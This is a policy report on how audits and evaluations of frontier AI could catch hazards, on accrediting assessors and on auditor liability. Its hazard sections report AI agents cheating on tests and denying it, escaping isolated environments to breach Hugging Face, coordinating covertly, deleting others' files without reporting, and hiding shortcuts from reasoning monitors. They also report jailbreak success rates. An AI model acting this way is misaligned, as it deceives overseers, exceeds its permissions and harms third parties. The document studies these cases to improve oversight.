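Outside evaluators have published many worrying findings about frontier models. No frontier developer has yet been audited under the Illinois Act, because its audit requirement starts in 2028, so counting findings would not be a fair way to compare audits with evaluations. It is fairer to take each known hazard, whoever found it, and ask whether an auditor or an evaluator could have noticed it. The answer depends largely on where the hazard lies.

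| Where the hazard lies | Example at Tarn | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities or behaviour | The model can plan a cyberattack, or cheats when a task is hard | Tests of the model |
| Its safeguards | A disguised request gets past the filter | Attacks on the version people use |
| The developer's processes | Staff misjudge an alert, or leave a monitor switched off | Logs, settings and interviews |
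| Unforeseen use | Someone runs the model in a way that nobody thought to test | Mostly reports of incidents |

### Abilities and behaviour

Evaluators have been most successful at finding hazards in what models can do and tend to do. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, which solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra was also the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Irregular's result is consistent with that rating. But new models are usually better at hacking than old ones, so Irregular measured the size of a hazard that most people expected.

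Tests of behaviour have produced more surprises. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all cheated on cyber tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. For example, they searched the internet for answers or attacked systems outside the task. The cheating rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), an article on the Chinese site ifeng. Models did not always admit to cheating when asked, and the researchers could not catch every case by reading the models' written reasoning.

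The institute also found a hazard in its own laboratory. It had set up one task wrongly, which made it impossible to complete. The model kept trying and eventually ran code to reach internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alarm. No harm followed, and the institute tightened its test systems.

METR had reported the same tendency a few months earlier. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) quotes METR as writing that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". One model that was supposed to update an app made a screenshot of a fake version instead. Developers therefore had a public warning before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers to cheat on a test.

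The widest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It covers ordinary tasks done by agents, models that use tools and work through a job on their own. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of 20 models. The highest rates were 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

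Small differences between models mean little, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 4% and 50%, however, is far too large to be chance. The scores are also averages over 25 scenarios, so a model could score 0.8% by cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others. That would matter a great deal to a customer whose work resembled that scenario. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

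It is too early to know whether developers with poor scores will change anything. OpenAI had already announced in August that it was expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. This may have contributed to its low cheating rate in December, although newer models could cheat less for other reasons. GPT-6 Astra still went beyond the scope of its tasks in independent tests, according to Gooding.

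An auditor reading records would have found none of this unless the developer had already measured the cheating and had not disclosed it. In that case, the auditor might be the only outsider to see the results.

### Safeguards

Gray Swan also attacks the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. A single attempt had a 2.9% chance of getting past the biological safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4% and 5.7%. Faisal reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the single-attempt figures understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

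The ranking changes with the kind of attack. Google's newest models cheat more than OpenAI's but were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A good result on one safeguard is therefore weak evidence about another, and an evaluator has to test each one.

A test of safeguards also applies only where those safeguards are on. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during a cyber test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. An outsider who tested that configuration would have had good reason to feel reassured, but OpenAI was running internal cyber tests without those protections. An auditor with a list of internal systems and their settings could have discovered this without testing a model.

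### Processes

Some process errors are very hard to detect in the finished model. Suppose Tarn trains a model with a penalty for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model may then avoid the penalty by mentioning fewer shortcuts in its reasoning while taking just as many.

An evaluator who relied on the written reasoning would see fewer shortcuts and might report an improvement. He could find the hidden shortcuts by comparing the reasoning with what the model did, but probably not their cause, which is in the training settings. If Tarn had promised not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, an auditor could check the settings against that promise. She would need a technical expert to help read them, and a reason to choose that training run for her sample.

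In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber risk. The company's framework calls for special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceives its developer or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them, which would violate California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this one did not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

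Testing the finished model could not have settled this dispute. An evaluator might have measured the model's autonomy, but not determined which safeguards OpenAI had in place on the release date or what it had promised. An auditor could have used records to establish which safeguards were in place. Establishing what OpenAI had promised would have been harder, because the rule is too ambiguous to be a suitable criterion. A careful auditor would have asked OpenAI to rewrite the rule before accepting the work, and that request might have been more useful than the audit itself. The Midas Project raised the issue using public documents, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

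### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, the agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The incident involved a model's behaviour, its safeguards, the company's processes and a use that nobody had foreseen.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion involving more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with public models (Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It described the test environment as highly isolated and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally.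 This preliminary statement did not mention the earlier warnings that OpenAI disclosed in August.

#### What OpenAI had tested

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. It had reduced the safeguards on the models to measure their full ability, as a good evaluator would.

OpenAI had not prepared for what the agents would do when they got stuck. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company did not create a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure in this situation until after the incident. It already had software that monitored the written reasoning of models in many training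 runs and in most internal coding work, but the software was not running on these evaluations.

#### What people noticed at the time

OpenAI's report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) together give this sequence:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its importance |
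| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to the message board | Staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team fixed a known weakness, rebuilt the system by 8 July and then resumed the tests |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It stopped the activity and disclosed the breach |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials at OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and made the connection to Hugging Face |

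These are real detections, and three of them came before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement about its reasoning monitor is a different kind of evidence. It is a calculation that the company's current system would have called in the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with what it learned from the incident, and a monitor is bound to do well on a case that helped shape it. The early July version might have done worse.

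The warnings were missed mostly because of failures of process. Staff saw the signs, but the information did not reach the right people, or they did not think it serious enough to stop the test. Further testing of the model would not have corrected that. If OpenAI had promised to monitor every high-risk evaluation, an auditor could have helped by comparing a list of evaluations with a list of monitored systems. A yearly visit might easily have missed the weeks between the first message in May and the breach in July, but the gap in monitoring could well have existed before May.

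An external evaluator might also never have seen the model that did most of the damage. It was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and under the GPAI Code, outsiders test a model before it goes on the market.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated afterwards and published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the outage in early July. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for how its staff responded to the early warnings.

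OpenAI then made changes that an auditor could check. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also isolated its test systems further, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

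#### Did OpenAI break a stated obligation?

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that several critics thought the July models had reached that level. The Midas Project's founder called this the plain reading but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. The definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face would qualify. OpenAI did not answer the question directly. It presumably never rated the July models Critical, since Astra was the first model to which it gave that rating.

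The other accusation concerns the safeguards disputed in February, when OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI would find it hard to repeat that defence for the July agents, which worked independently for days, and it has confirmed that important protections were off. This looks like the better-founded accusation, but the rule applies to large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could argue that a test run is not deployment. Nobody has proved either accusation. An auditor would first have had to decide what "deployment" and "all severity levels" mean.

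OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the incident to American states. Arnold and Llerena write that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that this incident meets every part of that definition. An auditor could therefore have given OpenAI a clean opinion on incident reporting in the month its agents broke into another company. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

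### Unforeseen use

Capability evaluations and compliance audits are both poor ways to discover a use that nobody imagined, because evaluators test for threats that someone has thought of and auditors check promises that someone has written down. Faisal reports that in the July incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages, dividing up the work and sharing what they learned. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this coordination, and a framework written for single agents would have given an auditor nothing to check. Hugging Face's security staff, who had no part in any assurance arrangement, stopped the intrusion.

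Evaluators can widen the range of threats they consider by inviting the public to attack models. Gray Swan runs public contests with cash prizes and uses the successful attacks in its later tests. In its November 2026 contest, attackers broke the safeguards of 24 models at rates from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt. But the organisers choose what counts as a successful attack, so contests are better at finding new ways to cause known harms than at finding new harms.

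A good investigation after an unforeseen incident may reveal more than either form of assurance could have beforehand. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for root causes, with enough access to search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also repeat parts of the training with some data removed. This would combine an evaluator's technical skill with an auditor's access to records.

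OpenAI's change of mind is a good argument for such work. OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). If investigators had stopped at the security problem, OpenAI might have repaired the test environment without changing the models' behaviour.

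### Do audits prevent what they would otherwise find?

Defenders of audits can argue that a list of hazards found will always favour evaluators, because an audit can work without finding any. If Tarn's staff know that an auditor will compare test dates with launch dates, they will run the tests on time, and her report will be clean.

This is plausible, but the same argument could be used to defend a useless audit, since a careless auditor would also produce a clean report. To distinguish deterrence from careless auditing, researchers would have to compare how often developers break their promises with and without audits. California has required developers to follow their frameworks since January 2026, two years before the Illinois audits begin. If companies keep their records from those years, the first auditors could count the breaches that occurred before audits began.

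To deter a breach, the consequences also have to outweigh the gain. Suppose Tarn could make $5 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a week earlier. The Illinois penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, so Tarn would come out ahead even if the auditor were certain to catch it. Most of the deterrence would have to come from how customers, insurers and the press reacted to the published report. Experience elsewhere is mixed at best. Most platforms still had a negative overall opinion in the second year of DSA audits, and outside inspectors had approved both the French maker of faulty breast implants and the Brumadinho dam in Brazil.

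Published evaluations can deter too. A developer that expects Gray Swan to publish its model's cheating rate has a reason to train its next model not to cheat. It also has a reason to train for the test, so Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

Deterrence also works only on people who are choosing whether to break a rule. A misplaced training penalty like Tarn's would be an accident. The OpenAI staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June seem to have misjudged an alert, and a fine would hardly have improved their judgement. A rule about when to stop a test might have helped, and an auditor could have asked in advance whether one existed.

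## Should AI assessors be accredited as laboratories or as certifiers?

People who read an audit opinion or a test result have to trust the outside assessor who checked the developer, but few can judge whether that assessor is competent. In many industries, an authorised body makes this judgement for them through accreditation, which is formal recognition that an assessor is competent to do defined work.

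UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, has accredited BSI, the national standards body, to certify organisations' systems for managing AI. BSI was the first certifier to get this accreditation from UKAS, but it had already certified KPMG Australia by July 2025 (BSI, 2025), before UKAS had finished its pilot. Certifiers can usually work without accreditation, so a customer who sees a certificate should check whether the issuer is accredited for that kind of work.

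Accreditation bodies use a different standard for each kind of assessor. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, a page from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists separate standards for laboratories, for inspectors, and for certifiers of management systems, products and people. An evaluator who measures a model's hacking ability resembles a laboratory, while an auditor who checks Tarn's records is closer to a certifier.

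### Two templates

The standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), usually called ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water, for example, has to choose a suitable method, estimate how far its results might be wrong, and link them to a recognised reference. It also compares its results with those of other laboratories. It may claim to meet the standard only for a documented range of activities, so accreditation to test for lead would not cover tests for bacteria.

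Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 if they certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 if they certify products, processes or services. A certifier's auditors examine the client, and its staff review the audit report before it decides whether to issue a certificate. It then conducts surveillance audits of certified clients, and can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the client no longer meets the requirements.

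| | Testing laboratory | Certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 17025 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 or 17065 |
| Work | Measures properties of an item | Decides whether a system or product meets a published standard |
| Main concerns of the accreditation body | Methods, equipment, uncertainty, traceability | Impartiality, auditors' competence, how the certifier reaches decisions |
| Product | Test report | Certificate, followed by surveillance |
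| Closest work in AI | Capability evaluation with a fixed method | Compliance audit |

Follow-up surveillance matters for AI because developers keep changing their models. A laboratory's test report describes the version it received, and the laboratory has no duty to come back when the developer updates the model. A certifier does come back, but it may look only at the developer's procedures.

Certifying the model itself as a product would require a product standard, and no agreed standard defines a safe frontier model.

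### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes an organisation follows when it develops, provides or uses AI. If Tarn has a certificate, an auditor has found that its management system meets the standard within a stated scope. A customer can reasonably infer from the certificate that Tarn has assigned responsibilities and has procedures for assessing risk.

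The customer can't infer that Tarn's model is safe, that anyone outside the company tested it, or that the biology threshold is set at the right level. The scope might cover only the team that runs Tarn's customer-service chatbot and leave out the team that trains frontier models.

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1 and sets the rules for bodies that issue these certificates. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so Tarn could not use it to put a safety mark on a model. The certificate must also identify the version of the client's "statement of applicability", which lists the controls that apply to the client. A careful customer would ask for that statement as well as the certificate.

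Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not outsource the certification work, advise its clients on managing AI or risk, or carry out their internal audits under another name. Before the audit, it has to ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or records of how well controls work. If it can't audit the system properly without that material, it has to wait until the client grants access. This is stricter than the practice in the DSA audits, where firms issued reports with conclusions missing.

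Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for four years or more, and must have spent at least a year on work involving AI, which can be one of the four. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. These are sensible qualifications for checking whether Tarn carried out its risk reviews. They do not ensure that an auditor could tell a good test of hacking ability from a poor one, although the audit team as a whole must understand machine learning.

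### A laboratory applies for a cyber test

Suppose a laboratory wants accreditation for a test of dangerous cyber ability. It gives a model 100 programs with known security flaws and counts how many the model can exploit. The laboratory could probably meet most of the requirements if it claimed to measure only the model's skill at exploiting such flaws, but it could not yet meet them if it claimed to measure how dangerous the model would be in the world.

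#### Validation

A laboratory validates a method by confirming that it is adequate for an intended use. ISO/IEC 17025 gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water that a laboratory may also validate for human blood serum. The cyber laboratory would have to confirm that every task can be solved, that correct solutions earn credit and that wrong ones do not.

Existing tests often have faults that such checks would find. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examined a benchmark in which a model must write an input that triggers a known software flaw. The materials were inconsistent in 338 of the 1,507 tasks, or 22.4%. In a full run by the model GLM-5.3, the automatic scorer accepted 1,286 answers, but 89 did not reproduce the intended flaw, and there was too little evidence to judge another 10. Excluding these 99 answers lowered the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%.

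The lower figure is the right one for measuring whether a model can reproduce a particular flaw. But an attacker may not care which flaw an input triggers, so some of the 89 answers could still be evidence of dangerous ability.

Faults in a test can also make a model look weaker than it is. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government bodies from several countries tested two models on hacking tasks. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A stronger model might have worked around these faults.

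A laboratory must also verify the software that runs its tests before using it, because ISO/IEC 17025 treats software as equipment. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 was still reasoning at that point, so the software recorded empty answers. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. These benchmarks consist mostly of questions about knowledge and analysis, so errors in tests of actual hacking may be smaller or larger.

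A laboratory can correct all of these faults with enough care. Validating its score as a measure of real-world danger would be much harder, because the laboratory would need to compare scores with what models achieve in real attacks, and few such cases are public.

#### Uncertainty

Repeating a test removes only part of the uncertainty in its score. If Tarn's model always solves 46 of the 100 tasks and never solves the other 54, ten attempts at each task would give the same 46% as one attempt. But a different hundred tasks of the same kind could easily have given a score between 36% and 56%, and the laboratory should report that range.

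Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about success rates fell over the first five attempts at each task but hardly changed over the next five. A laboratory with a limited budget may therefore do better to write new tasks than to run each existing one more than five times.

Tarn wants the laboratory to state that Tarn's model is below a limit of 50%. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory first needs a decision rule, which defines how the statement must account for uncertainty. The laboratory can make the statement if the rule considers only the score of 46%, but not if the whole range has to be below 50%. It must agree on the rule with its customer unless the specification already contains one. Tarn is the customer and benefits from the more lenient rule, so a regulator that relies on the result should write the rule into the specification.

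The laboratory can test particular elicitation settings, but it can't quantify the effect of weak elicitation because its experiments cover only the settings someone thought to vary. In the joint exercise, doubling the number of tokens the models could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million, produced almost no additional successes. Raising the randomness setting from the lowest to the highest value tested cut one model's average score on one benchmark by about 39%. A laboratory reporting honestly would give a numerical range for the effect of task choice and a written warning about elicitation.

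#### Reference items

A laboratory that measures lead can buy a reference material, a sample whose lead content a competent producer has certified. If its instrument gives a different figure for that sample, the laboratory knows something is wrong. ISO/IEC 17025 requires traceability, an unbroken chain of calibrations that connects a result to an appropriate reference, normally a unit such as the kilogram. Where no such unit exists, as with hacking ability, a laboratory may instead use certified reference values, or methods that are clearly described, accepted as fit for purpose and supported by suitable comparisons.

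An open-weight model would make a practical reference item because every laboratory can download an identical copy and it does not decay as a chemical sample can. A laboratory could test it before each evaluation and investigate any change in its score, which might come from a broken tool or an altered task.

Before a downloaded model could serve as a certified reference, somebody would have to establish its score under a fixed setup. The model would also tend to be weaker than the one under test, so the laboratory would need several reference models and have to add stronger ones regularly.

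#### Comparison between laboratories

In an interlaboratory comparison, two or more laboratories test the same or similar items under conditions fixed in advance. If an organiser then judges each laboratory's performance against set criteria, the exercise is called proficiency testing. It can reveal errors that a laboratory would repeat every time it checked its own work.

Evaluators of dangerous cyber ability have little experience of comparing their results with one another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three published joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes, from November 2024 to July 2025, and none since. In the third, which Seah and colleagues describe, the participants divided the cyber work so that different institutes studied different settings. This was efficient but could not show whether two institutes would get the same score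 for the same model.

Berriche and colleagues' results give some reason to expect disagreement. When they ran ten models through one standardised setup, nine moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. But in the joint exercise, changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success.

A proper comparison would not be hard to design. Five laboratories could receive the same open-weight model and the same tasks, agree on the conditions, and send their scores to an organiser that took no part in the testing. This would show how well they follow a common procedure. In a second round, each could use its own elicitation methods, which would show how much their results depend on skill.

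### Inspection as a third template

Much of the external assessment of frontier models, such as red-teaming and adequacy reviews, depends on judgement and is neither a fixed test nor a routine audit. ISO/IEC 17020, *Requirements for bodies performing inspection* (2026), may suit this work better. An inspector examines a product, installation or process and determines whether it meets detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement", general ones. The inspection can take place as early as the design stage.

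An inspector at Tarn could start with the laboratory's cyber score, examine the filters and access controls, and judge whether they give adequate protection against misuse. Inspectors may use other assessors' results in this way. They may also report their findings without deciding whether these meet any requirement, which would suit a red team.

This template's weakness is that accreditation does not make "adequate" any more precise, so two accredited bodies could still reach opposite conclusions about Tarn. Inspectors of frontier safeguards also have far fewer past failures to learn from than, say, lift inspectors.

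Inspection therefore seems a reasonable template for adequacy reviews, as long as the inspector publishes the reasons for each judgement. It would be a poor substitute for laboratory methods where a repeatable test exists. One organisation could hold both accreditations and so test a model as a laboratory and review the safeguards as an inspection body.

### Current schemes and plans

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government chose to start raising the quality of outside assessors by certifying or registering individuals. The first steps are a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and the roadmap suggests that AI auditors could be the first specialists to get professional certification. The government also considered certifying the processes assessors use and accrediting firms, but judged the market too immature to get the full benefit of either.

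The roadmap estimates that 524 companies work in the British AI assurance market, but the quality of their services is unclear. Some certifications of individuals' skills exist, though no issuer had UKAS accreditation when the roadmap was published. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with the first round of applications due in spring 2026.

Certifying people makes sense while methods are changing, because a skilled evaluator can move to a better test without waiting for a new standard. But it gives weaker assurance about any particular result, because a well-qualified person can still use a faulty benchmark or run out of time.

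Other countries mostly rely on companies to assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap. The most explicit certification scheme in its sample is in Dubai's international financial centre, which uses its data protection commissioner's existing power to accredit certifiers. California will designate verification organisations but does not require them to be accredited. NATA, Australia's national accreditation body, argues in *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that its peer review system would suit AI because its reviewers know the technology and its risks.

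Management-system certification is the most developed, since ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 give accreditation bodies definite requirements to check. BSI presents ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. The standard may well improve the quality of certificates, but not of model evaluations.

### Would early accreditation freeze weak methods?

The main objection to accrediting evaluators now, raised by business groups in California, is that it could favour some methods too early. The UK government similarly argues that certifying assurance processes could imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. It also cites cybersecurity certification under the Common Criteria scheme, which takes six months to a year on average. If approving a cyber test took that long, METR's time horizons would grow about three- to tenfold in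 the meantime at their current pace, and the test might be too easy by the time the laboratory could use it.

Accreditation could also favour established firms. Many companies avoided the Common Criteria because of the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on specialist safety evaluation of frontier AI, mostly in small organisations that could not easily spare staff for the paperwork.

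Under ISO/IEC 42006's rules for auditors, someone with years of experience auditing information security and one year of working with AI could qualify fairly easily, but a researcher who has spent ten years testing models and has never audited a management system could not. The standard also lets lead auditors temporarily count information-security audits in place of AI ones, because few people have experience of AI audits. This is reasonable for certifying management systems, but a regulator that applied the same rules to evaluators would exclude some of the best.

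Supporters of accreditation can reply that it need not cover a whole field or last forever. ISO/IEC 17025 limits a laboratory's claims to named activities. It also lets laboratories use methods they developed themselves, and a laboratory that adopts a revised method must repeat its checks only as far as necessary. An accreditation body could therefore approve a procedure for writing, checking and scoring cyber tasks, and let the laboratory replace the tasks as models improve.

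The general standards change slowly. The inspection standard went from 2012 to 2026 without a new edition, and inspection bodies have three years to move to the latest one, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. But a laboratory can still adopt a new AI test under an old edition, because these standards prescribe how an assessor should work, not which test to use. California's legislators considered revising the test criteria themselves more often. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission review its standards every year, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

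A narrow scope lets a developer advertise its accreditation without explaining how little it covers. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Accreditation bodies could also come under pressure. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the institutions around AI evaluation are so new that industry could capture them.

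These objections are strong against requiring accreditation for every evaluator, but much weaker against offering it for particular tests. A regulator could now reasonably expect firms that certify management systems to be accredited. For evaluators, it could start with methods that have been compared across laboratories, and continue to accept work from unaccredited teams on threats that no such method covers. Every report that carries an accreditation mark should name the accredited test beside it, so that readers do not mistake a result on known software flaws for a judgement on the whole model.

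## Who answers when an auditor or evaluator is wrong?

An accredited auditor might still report that Tarn ran every safety test when it had skipped one, or an accredited evaluator might miss a dangerous ability. People who suffered a loss as a result and wanted the assessor to pay would usually have to sue for negligence. Courts have long limited who can bring such a claim against an auditor, but mostly in cases about lost money, so it is unclear how far those limits would protect an auditor whose mistake contributed to deaths.

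### The standard of care

To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused them harm by breaking it. A professional breaks the duty by failing to do what a competent member of the profession would have done in the circumstances, so one who gives a wrong opinion has not necessarily been negligent.

As chief judge of New York's highest court, Cardozo (1931) applied this standard to auditors in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern, a rubber importer that was secretly insolvent. A Stern employee had added $706,843 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and the auditors included them in the total without checking. Nothing in the journal supported the entry, and the 17 invoices behind it had no shipping or order numbers. The auditors also learned that Stern had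 pledged the same accounts to as many as four banks at once, but they accepted the employee's explanation. Cardozo thought a jury could fairly find the auditors negligent, though he warned that it is easy to be suspicious once everyone knows about a fraud.

A court could judge an AI compliance auditor much the same way. If Tarn's safety team lists 12 releases and the product logs contain 13, a competent auditor would ask about the missing release. The court can also use the attestation standards to determine what evidence the auditor should have collected.

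Evaluators have no comparable standard, so a court would probably ask what other evaluators were doing at the time and whether this one followed his own published method. If he tried each task once and ignored error messages from a broken tool, his work would be hard to defend. If he made several attempts with a good setup and still missed something the model could do, he probably met the standard. Courts can also decide that a profession's usual practice is too lax, and that is a real possibility in a field this young.

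### Who may sue a financial auditor?

The auditors in *Ultramares* had probably been negligent when they certified Stern's balance sheet. They knew Stern would show it to lenders and had supplied 32 numbered copies, but nobody had mentioned Ultramares to them. Ultramares lent Stern money after reading the balance sheet, and later sued the auditors. A jury awarded it $187,576, but Cardozo ruled that the auditors owed Ultramares no duty of care and did not have to pay for their negligence. Otherwise, he wrote, a single mistake could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

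He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seller asked public weighers to certify the weight of a shipment of beans and give the buyer a copy. The certificate was wrong, and the buyer overpaid. The weighers had to compensate the buyer because the certificate's sole purpose was to inform that buyer. Auditors remain liable to outsiders for fraud, which includes claiming knowledge they do not have.

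In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords set a similar limit in Britain. Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then taken it over, relying on accounts that it said the auditors had checked negligently. The Lords decided that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, so no court had to determine whether they had been careless. An adviser is liable for this kind of loss only if the statement went to a known recipient for a specific purpose that the adviser knew about, and the recipient relied on it. A statutory audit exists to help shareholders as a group oversee the company, not to help them or anyone else decide whether to buy shares. Caparo's claim failed even though it already owned some shares when it bought the rest.

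### Who relies on an AI opinion?

Under these two cases, most readers of a published AI audit would have weak claims.

| Claimant | Use of the report | Claim against the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn | Hired the auditor to write it | Strong if she was careless, because they have a contract |
| A bank that the auditor knew would use it to decide whether to buy the model | Relied on it for that purpose | Plausible |
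| A customer who found it on Tarn's website | Relied on it, like any number of strangers | Weak |
| Someone whom an attacker injured with the model's help | Almost certainly never read it | Uncertain, because the two cases concern financial loss |

For catastrophic risk, the most important claimants are people injured by a model who have no contract with its auditor. Cardozo noted that a careless manufacturer may have to compensate people its product injures, even if they have no contract with it, but he declined to apply that rule to words that cause a financial loss. An auditor's statement about a dangerous model falls somewhere between the two cases, because it consists of words but the harm could be physical.

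The Illinois safety act, in the General Assembly's text, penalizes only the developer for skipping an audit or breaking a safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover those penalties, and a violation gives private parties no right to sue. An auditor who wrongly clears Tarn therefore faces no penalty under the act. But the act leaves rights under other laws intact, so an injured person could still try an ordinary negligence claim against her.

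### The PIP breast implants

The closest precedent for such a claim is probably the scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. EU law required a notified body, a certifier designated by a government, to audit PIP's quality system and examine the implants' design. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the certifier made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never had the implants inspected.

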